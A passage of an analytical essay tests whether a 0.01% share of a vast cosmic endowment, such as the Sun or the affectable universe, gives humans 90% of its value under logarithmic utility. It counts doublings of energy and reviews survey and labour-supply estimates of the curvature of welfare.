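# Logarithmic utility of resources and the value of a tiny share of a vast endowment

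## The claim that a tiny share is nearly as good as everything

Logarithmic utility is the hypothesis that every doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount to their welfare. One more loaf of bread a day would then do as much for someone who has one loaf as a thousand more would do for someone who has a thousand. The idea dates from the eighteenth century, when mathematicians used it to explain how people value lotteries and insurance. Writers on the long-term future have since made similar claims about the endowment, meaning all the energy and matter that a future civilisation could divide, such as the Sun's output or the stars within reach. If welfare is logarithmic, a very small share of the endowment may give people much of what the whole would give them, because growing from present resources to that share can take most of the doublings needed to reach the whole.

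Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make such a claim about a future that humans share with digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have interests that matter in their own right. They expect that some of these minds could be super-beneficiaries, far more efficient than humans at turning resources into their own welfare, and list nine ways this might happen, from easy copying to faster thought. The term replaces "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for an imagined creature that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. On a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, everything ought to go to them, even if humanity perishes.

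Shulman and Bostrom set three policies side by side:

- Humans get 100% of resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 100% of resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, including the welfare of newly created people, they estimate that the 99.99/0.01 split is approximately 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From what they call an ordinary human perspective, the split "may" be 90% or more as desirable as humans having everything. Since neither side would lose much, they think it attractive to make the split more likely and both extremes less likely, whether to hedge against moral error, to respect moral disagreement, or for reasons of realpolitik. They say the greater challenge is keeping such an arrangement in place once digital minds outnumber humans. *Propositions Concerning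 Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats the policies and both estimates unchanged.

The two estimates have very different support. The 99.99% figure follows arithmetically from assuming that the welfare of super-beneficiaries rises in proportion to their resources, so losing one ten-thousandth of the resources means losing one ten-thousandth of the welfare. The estimate for humans cannot rest on the same assumption, because 0.01% of the resources would then produce only 0.01% of the value. For that estimate to hold, human welfare must flatten out a great deal as resources grow. Shulman and Bostrom give no welfare function (a rule that assigns an amount of welfare to each amount of resources). Their only stated reason for the human estimate is the "astronomical wealth" that digital minds would make possible, many orders of magnitude above present totals.

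In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentator working for the research group Arb Research notes that even if an economy produces a huge amount per human, it doesn't follow that 0.01% of the output is 90% as good for humans as all of it. Presumably the missing step is that further resources do little for people who already live very well, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* doesn't state it. The objection seems right, and it matters because welfare can level off in many ways as resources grow, not all of which give a figure near 90%.

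The later *Propositions* also suggests that the two philosophers hold the 0.01% figure loosely. It offers three possible minimum shares for humans and calls the case for each plausible but decreasingly strong: a fantastically good life for everybody, one quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, or something like 10% of everything for humanity as a whole. For 8.2 billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to about 0.0008% of the total, about a twelfth of what the split would give them. Ten percent is a thousand times what the split would give them, but if the 90% estimate is correct, the increase could add no more than the last tenth of the value.

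### Marginal utility and the logarithm

Marginal utility is the extra welfare that one more unit of a resource brings, and it diminishes when each further unit brings less than the one before. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli described a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. By the standard rule of the time, the ticket was worth 10,000 ducats to anybody. Bernoulli thought that the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price, because the money would do each of them a different amount of good.

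Bernoulli turned this into a precise hypothesis: the welfare that a small gain brings is inversely proportional to what the person already has. Someone twice as rich gets half as much from the next ducat. If *x* is a person's fortune, a tiny increase *dx* adds welfare *dy* = *b dx*/*x*, where *b* is a constant, and adding up all the tiny increases from a starting fortune *a* gives

*y* = *b* log(*x*/*a*).

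The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach it from 1, so the logarithm of 8 is 3, that of 1,024 is 10, and that of a million is just under 20. With a suitable choice of *b*, the formula makes welfare, *y*, equal to the number of times the starting fortune has doubled.

A man who owns 100 ducats needs another 100 to double his wealth, then 200 to double it again, then 400, and under the hypothesis each doubling is worth the same to him. Bernoulli works through an example in which this man stakes 50 ducats on a fair coin toss. If he loses, he has 50 ducats left and is down one full doubling. If he wins, he has 150 and is up only about 0.58 of a doubling. The bet leaves his expected wealth unchanged but lowers his expected welfare, so he should value his position at the square root of 50 × 150, a little under 87 ducats. Taking the bet is therefore equivalent to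 losing more than 13 ducats, compared with about 6 for a man who starts with 200 and stakes the same amount.

Bernoulli's direct argument for the hypothesis is closer to a restatement than a proof. He compares a person who owns 100,000 ducats with one who owns 100,000 half-ducats, and says that a ducat means exactly as much to the first as a half-ducat does to the second. He also allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom, and he applied the theory only to one person at different levels of wealth, because some people care more about a ducat than others do. His examples are merchants with cargoes worth thousands of ducats or rubles, so they give no evidence about whether the curve keeps its shape from a present-day income up to a galaxy.

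Logarithmic welfare is easier to understand when compared with linear and saturating welfare. With linear welfare, each unit of resources adds as much welfare as the last, an assumption Bernoulli attributes to the mathematicians before him. With saturating welfare, adding resources brings welfare closer to a ceiling but never above it. An early version, in which welfare stops rising abruptly, comes from the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer, whose 1728 letter Bernoulli prints at the end of his paper. Cramer was trying to explain why no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats to play a coin-tossing game whose average payout is infinite. He treated any prize above 2^24 ducats, about 17 million, as worth no more than 2^24. He admitted that a hundred million ducats give more satisfaction than ten million, though not ten times as much, and proposed as an alternative that satisfaction grows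 with the square root of wealth.

Logarithmic welfare has no ceiling, though people sometimes speak as if it did. It keeps rising with resources, but more and more slowly. The table shows how much welfare a person gains over the starting point under each assumption, scaled so that the first doubling of resources always adds one unit. The saturating column uses a simple curve with a ceiling two units above the starting point.

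| Resources, as a multiple of the starting amount | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 1.998 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1.999998 |

### Three statements that sound alike

Someone who says that a tiny share is nearly as good as everything could mean any of the following:

- The share gives humans a large gain over their lives today.
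- The share gives humans most of the gain that the whole endowment could give them.
- What humans would still gain by moving from the share to the whole is small in absolute terms.

The table is enough to show how these differ. Suppose that the endowment is 1,048,576 times what humans have now and that they receive 1,024 times what they have now, a share of just under a thousandth. If welfare is linear in resources, they gain a great deal over today but only about a thousandth of what was possible. If it is logarithmic, they get 10 doublings out of 20, which is half of the possible gain. If it saturates, they get 99.9% of the possible gain. But even that percentage could be a trivial improvement, because people who already live close to the ceiling have almost nothing left to gain.

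Logarithmic utility gives a figure like 90% only when the endowment is so large that the doublings humans forgo are a small part of the total number of doublings. With a share of 0.01%, humans forgo a little over thirteen.

Most popular versions of the claim support only the weaker point that a tiny share would be a large gain over what people have today. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an early 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tells well-off readers who fear a future "permanent underclass" that even if a few oligarchs capture everything, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in some philanthropist's galaxy. "You'll be fine" fairly describes that outcome, but the outcome is no evidence that a moon is 90% as good as a galaxy. Even sympathetic retellings of Shulman and Bostrom shift toward the weaker point. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital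 Minds'* says the bargain leaves humans "with a very high standard of living" but omits the comparison with humans having everything.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post of July 2026, accepts that a tiny share would bring a large gain but denies that this is most of what was possible. It criticizes a scenario in which the wealth people hold when advanced AI arrives turns into lasting property in space. The author grants that the poor of that world would be rich by present standards and that luxury has steeply diminishing returns, but argues that years of life may be different. The number of years someone can live grows almost in proportion to the energy they control, so the owner of one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. This is a serious challenge to the 90% estimate, but it depends on both a physical claim and a welfare claim. The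 post argues mainly for the physical claim, that lifespan grows in proportion to resources. The welfare claim is that the billionth year is worth as much as the hundredth, and the author says only that years are "not obviously" like mansions.

Bostrom had raised the same doubt in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observes there that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means, which suggests that marginal utility falls quickly once people have met their basic needs. But he adds that future technology could turn resources into greater mental powers and much longer subjective lives, and that it is "by no means clear" that the value of these must decline sharply. *Astronomical Waste* is one of the two works that Shulman and Bostrom cite for the size of the endowment, so one of their own sources gives a reason to doubt that humans would have little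 use for it. The Arb Research commentator noticed this tension but found no outright contradiction, because Bostrom hedges in both places.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly concludes that self-interested preferences usually have rapidly diminishing returns, but that a person can coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. The essay also describes a split much like Shulman and Bostrom's, in which people with common-sense ideals take the Milky Way, total utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, and both groups come close to the best they could have had. This result depends on the essay's assumption that a common-sense utopia achieves most of the value its supporters care about. For people who want bliss in proportion to resources, one galaxy among very many would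 fall far short of the best they could have had.

The last possibility is that the remaining gain is small in itself. *Open Thread 415*, a follow-up to the essay about moons, comes close to this view when it says that going from a six-digit to an eight-digit fortune before advanced AI arrives would get a person little more than pride, though a neighbour's permanently bigger moon might grate. Logarithmic utility does not support this view, because it makes moving from 0.01% of the endowment to all of it worth as much as moving from 5,000 dollars a year to 50 million. Anyone who finds the remaining gain negligible must think that welfare saturates, or at least flattens out faster than the logarithm does.

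The statements therefore call for different choices, which are easiest to make in this order:

- For a large gain over today, one has to settle how big the share is compared with what humans use now, how many people divide it, and how welfare rises between present resources and the share.
- For most of the possible gain, one needs all of that and also the welfare curve from the share up to the whole endowment, far beyond any human experience. Next comes the point from which to measure the percentage: life today, or the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Then one has to decide what counts as a gain to humans at all, since they might spend the whole on longer lives, copies of themselves, new people, moral aims or rank.
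- For a small remaining gain, the starting point drops out, because the difference between having the share and having the whole is the same wherever one begins to count. One still needs the curve between the two and a decision about what humans would do with the rest. The last choice is a yardstick for "small", and if the yardstick is what digital minds could do with the same resources, it requires a common unit for human and digital welfare.

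## Expressing the endowment and the share in doublings

Counting doublings requires a starting amount and a final amount in the same unit. Energy is the most convenient unit, because nearly everything people make or do uses some, and astronomers know roughly how much a star gives off. Money is unsuitable because nobody knows what a galaxy will cost. Wiblin and Shulman, one of the two philosophers behind the 90% estimate, also measure resources in energy in a podcast conversation about an economy run by AI and robots. Let *R* be the endowment divided by what humanity uses today, and *f* the share of the endowment that goes to humans.

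World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 1.9 × 10^13 watts, or roughly 2,300 watts for each of 8.2 billion people, about the power of an electric kettle. Shulman rounds to 10^13 watts, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the power that humanity controls at 12 trillion watts. Using either of these lower figures would change every count below by less than one doubling.

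The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets a standard value of 3.828 × 10^26 watts for the Sun's output. It also gives Earth's radius and the intensity of sunlight at Earth's distance, which is 1,361 watts per square metre. Multiplying that intensity by the area of Earth's disc gives 1.74 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reaching the planet, so the Sun emits about two billion times as much power as Earth receives.

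The largest endowment is what Ord calls the affectable universe, which is everything that a ship or light-speed signal leaving now could ever reach. The expansion of space puts the rest permanently out of reach. The affectable universe is a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius and contains about 20 billion galaxies, but estimates of the number of stars differ. Gott, Jurić and colleagues calculate in *A Map of the Universe* that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses 10^22, and Ord gives a range of 10^21 to 10^23.

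Most of these stars are dimmer than the Sun. Ord estimates their combined light at 4 × 10^46 watts, the output of about 10^20 Suns. Treating the affectable universe as 10^22 Sun-like stars therefore overstates its starlight about a hundredfold, which is less than seven doublings out of more than a hundred.

### The worked case for the Sun

Suppose that the endowment is the Sun's output, that humans get 0.01% of it, and that the same 8.2 billion people divide their share equally. The calculation takes five steps:

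1. Dividing 3.8 × 10^26 watts by 1.9 × 10^13 watts gives *R*, about 2 × 10^13, or 10^13.3.
2. A share of one ten-thousandth is then 2 × 10^9 times what humanity uses now. Each person gets two billion times today's energy, or about 4.7 trillion watts, which is a quarter of what the entire world uses at present.
3. Two billion is about 2^31, so the share is worth 31 doublings.
4. The whole output of the Sun would give each person 2 × 10^13 times today's energy, which is about 44 doublings.
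5. Dividing 31 by 44 gives 70%.

Under logarithmic utility, then, 0.01% of the Sun gives people about 70% of what the whole Sun could give them, measured from their lives today. (A different starting point for the measurement would change the percentage.)

The general formula follows from the same steps. Multiplying a person's resources by *fR* adds log(*fR*) to their welfare, and multiplying them by *R* adds log *R*. The fraction of the possible gain that the share delivers is therefore

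log(*fR*) / log *R* = 1 − log(1/*f*) / log *R*.

The base of the logarithm cancels out, so it is easiest to use base 10 and count zeros. A share of one in 10,000 has four zeros and the Sun's *R* is 10^13.3, so people miss out on 4/13.3, or 30%, of the possible gain. The next table repeats the calculation for other endowments and for two smaller shares.

| Endowment | *R* | Doublings in the whole | Fraction of the gain from 0.01% | From one in a million | From one in a billion |
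|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 10^4.0 | 13 | below today | below today | below today |
| The Sun | 10^13.3 | 44 | 70% | 55% | 32% |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 10^24.3 | 81 | 84% | 75% | 63% |
| Starlight of the affectable universe (Ord) | 10^33.3 | 111 | 88% | 82% | 73% |
| 10^22 Sun-like stars | 10^35.3 | 117 | 89% | 83% | 75% |

The first row shows that a small share of a vast endowment can be less than people have today. Sunlight reaching Earth is more than 9,000 times the energy people use now, so 0.01% of it would leave them with slightly less than they have. A share improves on today only if *R* is larger than 1/*f*. If humans kept Earth, Shulman estimates that harvesting 5% or 10% of its sunlight would supply a million watts per person, which is nearly nine doublings above present use.

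### What it takes to reach 90%

With a share of 0.01%, the fraction reaches 90% only when *R* is 10^40, because the share has four fewer zeros than the whole, and four is a tenth of 40. That is about 50,000 times the output of 10^22 Suns. So if welfare is logarithmic, Shulman and Bostrom's "90% or more" is slightly too high for the starlight of the entire affectable universe and much too high for the Sun. The small gap for the universe hardly matters, since they offered the figure loosely and 89% is about as good. The gap for the Sun does matter, because it means their estimate depends on humans and digital minds dividing galaxies, with people getting 0.01% of all of them.

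Solving the formula for the share needed to get 90% of the possible gain gives *f* = *R*^(−0.1). People would need about 5% of the Sun, but only about 0.03% of 10^22 Sun-like stars. The same formula can be applied to the other minimum shares that Bostrom and Shulman have suggested. A quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each of 8.2 billion people gives about 86% of the possible gain, and 10% of everything, which is some 12,000 times as much, gives about 97%.

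Errors about the size of the endowment have little effect. Ord points out that ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships travelling at nearly the full speed. Losing 99.9% of the endowment would be a catastrophe for anyone whose welfare is linear in resources, but under logarithmic utility it removes ten doublings and lowers the 89% in the last row to 88%. Waiting a billion years before setting out would put about a fifth of the galaxies out of reach, a loss of a third of a doubling.

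For the same reason, finding more energy than starlight helps less than one might expect. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as light, so Ord thinks starlight might be a tiny part of what a civilisation could use. In the extreme case where people could convert all the matter in the affectable universe entirely into energy and spend it evenly over ten billion years, *R* would be about 5 × 10^38, and 0.01% would yield 89.7% of the gain. Spending it all in a tenth of the time would raise that share by only 0.2 percentage points. Nobody knows how to use 98% of that matter, which is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies.

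### The size of the step from the share to the whole

Going from 0.01% of an endowment to all of it multiplies a person's resources by 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings (log2(10,000)), whether the endowment is the Sun, the Milky Way or the affectable universe. A bigger endowment raises the percentages by adding doublings that people get from their share. The doublings they forgo stay the same, so the percentages don't show whether the remaining gain is small in itself.

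Present-day inequality gives some sense of how large 13.3 doublings is. *Global Economic Inequality*, the first chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026, gives an average income of about $5,100 a year for the poorest half of the world's adults and $159,300 for the richest tenth, a ratio of 31, or about five doublings. Consumption is less unequal, and Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* reports that the richest tenth consumed 18 times as much as the poorest half in 2025, a little over four doublings. *The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020* (Milanovic 2024) compares countries and finds that median income in the rich core in 2018 was more than eight times that of the poor periphery, excluding China, after adjusting for prices. That is about three doublings, or four and a half without the adjustment.

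The gap between the richest and poorest twentieths of adults is also smaller than 13.3 doublings. The richest twentieth can average at most twice as much as the richest tenth, or $318,600. To be 13.3 doublings below that, the poorest twentieth would have to live on about $32 a year, far less than anyone could survive on. Only the very top of the distribution gives a larger gap. The richest one in a million adults average $248 million a year, which is nearly 50,000 times the average for the poorest half, or 15.6 doublings.

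Average income per person has risen about sixteenfold since 1800, according to the same chapter of the World Inequality Report. That is four doublings, so going from a 0.01% share to the whole endowment would be worth more than three times as much as all of that growth.

A defender of the tiny share could reply that doublings near the bottom matter more because they bring food, medicine and safety, whereas nobody knows what the thirty-second doubling would bring. That may well be right, but it requires replacing the logarithm with a curve that flattens out faster.

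Smaller shares leave even more doublings out of reach. One millionth of the Sun would give each person 20 million times today's energy, or 24 doublings, and leave another 20 out of reach. One billionth would give each person 20,000 times today's energy, or 14 doublings. Under the logarithm, that would be an enormous improvement on any life today, but it is less than a third of the possible gain, since the whole Sun would add another 30 doublings.

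### Assumptions behind the numbers

These figures are all for a fixed population and an equal division of the human share. Even with equal division, the average person's gain is a poor guide to some individuals' gains, because people now use different amounts of energy. Someone who uses ten times the average today would gain about 28 doublings from 0.01% of the Sun, out of a possible 41. Someone who uses a tenth of the average would gain 34 out of 47. The first person would get 67% of the possible doublings and the second 72%, a modest difference.

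Unequal division of the share would have a larger effect. The essay *If the stars were given out today* divides the stars in proportion to present wealth. By its figures, the two-fifths of people who own less than $10,000 would receive about an eightieth of an equal portion, or more than six doublings less. However unequal the division, anyone who got the same fraction of the whole as of the share would still be 13.3 doublings better off with the whole.

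The calculation also lets energy stand for all resources. The fractions in the table would stay the same if what people can make grew as a fixed power of the energy they control, because every count of doublings would be multiplied by the same number. For a square root, the 13.3 doublings would become 6.6. Energy cannot stand for things that no amount of it can multiply, such as a particular beach on Earth. Treating the endowment as a steady flow is another simplification, because fuel is a stock that people could burn quickly or slowly.

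Finally, the numbers don't account for people getting better at turning energy into what they want, as they have in the past. The Energy Institute reports that over 75 years, energy demand grew sixfold while the world economy grew 14-fold, so each unit of energy came to support more than twice as much output. About two-thirds of today's energy supply is still wasted as heat, but eliminating all of that waste would add only 1.6 doublings.

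An efficiency improvement that applied equally to the share and the whole would add the same number of doublings to both, so the gap would stay at 13.3 doublings and the fraction would rise. For 10^22 Sun-like stars, efficiency would have to rise about 50,000-fold to bring the fraction from 89% to 90%. Ord describes a much larger gain for computation: erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that waited 500 billion years for the universe to cool could in principle do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy. That would bring the fraction to about 91% for the affectable universe, but only to 84% for energy equal to the Sun's output. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, since hardware that works reliably at such temperatures may be impossible to build.

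## Checking how well a logarithm fits human welfare

The figures of 70% for the Sun and 89% for 10^22 Sun-like stars hold only if every doubling of resources adds the same welfare. Economists test this assumption by estimating curvature, written η (eta), which measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as resources grow. If one person has ten times the income of another, an extra dollar does 10^η times as much good for the poorer of the two. The dollar does both people equal good when η is 0 (linear welfare), ten times as much good for the poorer person when η is 1 (logarithmic welfare), and a hundred times as much when η is 2.

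The standard formula for the welfare that comes from an income *y* is (*y*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), which approaches log *y* as η approaches 1. Each doubling of income adds 2^(1−η) times as much welfare as the one before it. These gains grow if η is below 1, and if η is above 1 they shrink fast enough that welfare never passes a ceiling.

Estimates of η come from asking people how their lives are going and from watching what they choose.

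### Asking people about their lives

If η is 1 and people report their welfare accurately, average ratings should rise by the same amount with each doubling of income. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, looked for this pattern in Gallup polls from 155 countries, home to over 95% of the world's population. They were testing a popular claim that money stops mattering once people have met their basic needs, which supporters usually say happens at an income between $8,000 and $25,000. They found no such point. Life ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of national income per head, and a given proportional increase in income went with a rise in ratings about 2.7 times as large above $15,000 per head as below it. Taken literally, this means that η is below 1. They also compared households above and below $15,000 a year within 98 countries. Ratings rose more steeply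 with the logarithm of income among the richer households in 61 countries and less steeply in 37.

Other analyses of worldwide surveys suggest the opposite. *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* reports that among countries above $17,000 per head, the chance that somebody gives the highest possible rating varies by only about 2%. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* reports that a given proportional raise helps most at an income of around $665 a year, and still helps at higher incomes, but less. Depending on the data and method, a doubling of income is worth more to the rich than to the poor, less, or about the same. A logarithm is a reasonable compromise between these results, but they don't establish it as a law.

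Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η directly from about 212,000 observations in six surveys, which cover more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They searched for the value of η that best predicted people's happiness from their household income, after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage and employment. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). That interval rules out an exact logarithm, although four of the six surveys, taken alone, are consistent with one. At 1.26, each doubling of income adds about a sixth less than the last. The difference is hard to notice over a few doublings, but over dozens it would mean that a tiny share gives people almost all of the possible gain.

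Layard and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of incomes, where they found no clear relationship with happiness, so their estimate doesn't cover the very poor or the rich. They also assumed that η is the same at every income, so their method could not have detected a curve that changes shape as income rises.

Life satisfaction is a judgement people make on reflection, and it may differ from how they feel during the day. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stops rising at about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, checked this by asking 33,391 employed American adults, by phone at random moments, how they felt right then on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Across 1.7 million answers, happiness rose with the logarithm of income at practically the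 same rate above $80,000 (a slope of 0.110) as below it (0.109). According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, this linear relationship with log income held from $10,000 a year to over $500,000.

Killingsworth suspects that yes-or-no questions produced the earlier plateau. Better-off people gave the happiest available answer well over 80% of the time, so they had no way to report feeling better. But his own sample was not representative of the population, and *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes American and German studies that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

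The two sides then analysed the phone data together. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that the median person's happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income, but that the average combines two opposite departures from this pattern, which partly cancel out. Among the least happy 15% at each income, happiness barely rises beyond $100,000, while near the top of the happiness range it rises faster beyond $100,000 than below it. If people do differ in this way, no single η describes everybody, and over many more doublings of income the average would increasingly reflect the people whose happiness keeps rising steeply.

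The bends may not be real, though. Arslan (2024) reanalysed the same data in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* without assuming a threshold at $100,000, and found that a straight line fits the least happy group about as well as a bent one. The data above $200,000 are too sparse to tell.

Killingsworth has since found that millionaires and billionaires are significantly happier than people who earn more than $500,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). He compared his sample of American workers with two groups from older studies, millionaires around the world and members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. The magazine Money gives the number of wealthy respondents as about 2,200. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthiest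 groups close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

Whether these scores fit a logarithm depends on how we convert wealth into income. Suppose a low income is $15,000 a year and a middle income is $75,000, which is 2.3 doublings more. For the scores to fit a logarithm, the wealthy would then need an income of roughly $9 million a year, about seven doublings above the middle earners. A billionaire could spend that much, but someone who has $5 million and spends 4% of it each year lives on $200,000. If most of the wealthy respondents were like the second person, they were happier than a logarithm predicts. That could mean that η is below 1, or that cheerful people are more likely to get rich or to answer surveys.

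### From reported happiness to welfare

All these studies compare richer people with poorer people, which is different from measuring how money affects a given person. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman gives the example of a painful disease that lowers both a person's earnings and their happiness. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the joint analysis did not account for any such differences between people. They add that the analysis does not track any particular group as income changes, because someone among the least happy 15% at one income might rank much higher at another.

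This problem biases the estimate of η only if it is worse at some incomes than at others. An error that made every doubling of income look 50% more valuable than it is would not change the shape of the curve. But the error is probably uneven. If illness explains much of the misery at $15,000 a year and little of it at $500,000, the curve will look too steep at the bottom and the estimate of η will be too high.

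Layard and colleagues partly addressed the problem by following the same people in Germany and Britain over several years, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as temperament. The apparent benefit of a proportional raise fell by about a third, but the relationship kept much the same shape. Handing out money at random would give better evidence, and Shulman suggests learning from the cash transfers of the charity GiveDirectly. But gifts to very poor people can only show the benefit of money at very low incomes. To estimate η, researchers would have to give money to people with widely different incomes, and no donor could afford an experiment that reached even a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output.

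Sharing out the endowment would also differ from making one person richer than their neighbours, because it would make everybody richer at once. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that raising average income does not raise average well-being. Stevenson and Wolfers think comparisons between countries and over time show that he was wrong. Layard and colleagues take no side, because their method removes all differences between countries and years before estimating η.

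The steps on the survey scale may be unequal. Going from 8 to 9 could take a larger improvement in someone's life than going from 4 to 5. When experimenters ask people to rate how long noises last on a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings for longer noises bunch together near the top, whereas ratings on a scale with no upper limit are roughly proportional to the true durations. If people compress their happiness ratings in the same way, estimates of η will be too high.

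Layard and colleagues used the German survey to check whether one point stands for the same amount of happiness across the whole scale. Unexplained year-to-year changes in people's ratings were smaller near the top. If real happiness fluctuates by the same amount at every level, a point near the top must stand for more happiness than a point near the bottom. Correcting for this lowered η only from 1.26 to 1.24. That is reassuring about ordinary incomes, but the assumption behind the correction is very hard to check.

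A scale with a maximum score also cannot record very large gains. In a 2007 poll of about a thousand Americans that Stevenson and Wolfers examined, all eight people with household incomes above $500,000 gave the top answers, "very happy" and "very satisfied". In the phone data, Killingsworth and colleagues found that median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 a year than at $15,000, a difference of four doublings. At that rate, the 44 doublings in the Sun's output would add 54 points and take the median person past 100. The 117 doublings in 10^22 Sun-like stars would add 144 points. This doesn't prove that welfare has a ceiling, because ratings would reach their maximum even if welfare could keep rising.

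### Watching what people choose

Economists can estimate η without relying on the survey scale by observing how much people will pay to avoid a risk. Bernoulli's man with 100 ducats, who stakes 50 of them on a fair coin toss, should value his position at about 87 ducats if η is 1. If η were 10, he should value it at 54 and would give up nearly his whole stake to escape the bet.

Estimates based on people's behaviour towards risk vary widely. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game-show contestants that gives a value close to 0 and a study of insurance buyers that gives one above 10. Economists need a value of about 30 to explain by risk aversion alone why shares have earned so much more than safe investments. A single welfare curve of the standard kind cannot produce all these values, so behaviour towards risk must also depend on other things, perhaps including people's mistakes about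 how an outcome will make them feel.

Even consistent answers would measure welfare only if people were neutral towards risk in welfare itself. A woman whose welfare rises by the same amount with every ducat would also turn down the coin toss if she disliked gambling with her welfare. An economist who assumed she was risk neutral would wrongly conclude that each extra ducat adds less to her welfare than the last. Ord mentions this assumption in a comment on Shulman's post, where he also says that the usual estimates from risk are steeper than a logarithm.

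The economist Raj Chetty estimated η from how much people work instead of from their choices about gambles. A pay rise brings in more dollars per hour, but it also makes each dollar worth less to the worker. In the simplest case, where all income comes from wages, these two effects cancel if η is 1, and people keep working the same hours. If η is well above 1, people should cut their hours sharply when their pay goes up.

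*A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) applied a fuller version of this reasoning to 33 studies of working hours and found a mean η of 1. An η above 2 would require pay rises to reduce hours more sharply than the evidence allows. Chetty calculates that η must be below 1.25 if a pay rise makes people work more, as most studies find. The method requires an assumption about whether spending is worth more to people when they have less free time, but he estimates that plausible changes to this assumption move η by at most 0.25. This seems to be better evidence about welfare than insurance or game shows, although it concerns ordinary wages and people who still need to work.

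Governments also need a value for η when they compare benefits to rich and poor households. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending uses 1.3, which makes a pound worth about two and a half times as much to someone with half the typical income as to someone with the typical income. American guidance from 2023, which the government has since withdrawn, used 1.4. Officials choose these values with the help of studies like those above, so the agreement between the values and the studies adds little independent evidence.

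The choice can also involve a moral judgement. In *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin calls utility a theoretical construct for comparing ways to distribute resources and denies that it is a number in people's heads. He still thinks most recent estimates are similar to the logarithm. But if he is right about what utility is, more surveys could not settle how much a galaxy is worth to someone.

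### The distance between the data and the claim

Apart from the estimates based on risk, most of these values of η lie between 1 and 1.4, so a logarithm is a decent approximation for the incomes that researchers have studied. The next table compares the range of those incomes with the range that the claim about the endowment requires. The table's billionaire has exactly $1 billion and spends 4% of it, or $40 million, a year.

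| Range | Powers of ten | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| American workers, $10,000 to $500,000 (Killingsworth) | 1.7 | 6 |
| National income per head, $250 to $64,000 (Stevenson and Wolfers) | 2.4 | 8 |
| An American on $10,000 to the billionaire | 3.6 | 12 |
| The poorest national average to the billionaire | 5.2 | 17 |
| Average resources today to 0.01% of the Sun | 9.3 | 31 |
| Average resources today to the whole Sun | 13.3 | 44 |
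| Average resources today to 10^22 Sun-like stars | 35.3 | 117 |

The figure of 17 doublings is generous, because reaching it requires combining surveys that asked different people different questions and treating a dollar of spending as a fixed amount of energy. Several of the 17 are also below the average person's present income, whereas all the doublings in the last three rows are above it. For the Sun, comparing the share with the whole means comparing the 31st doubling with the 44th, and nobody has ever had resources close to the 31st.

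A good fit at ordinary incomes cannot show what happens there, because very different curves can look identical over the range of the data. Let *x* be a person's resources as a multiple of today's average, and compare three possible measures of welfare:

- log2(*x*), an exact logarithm.
- log2(*x*) − log2(1 + *x*/10^9), which flattens out once resources approach a billion times today's average.
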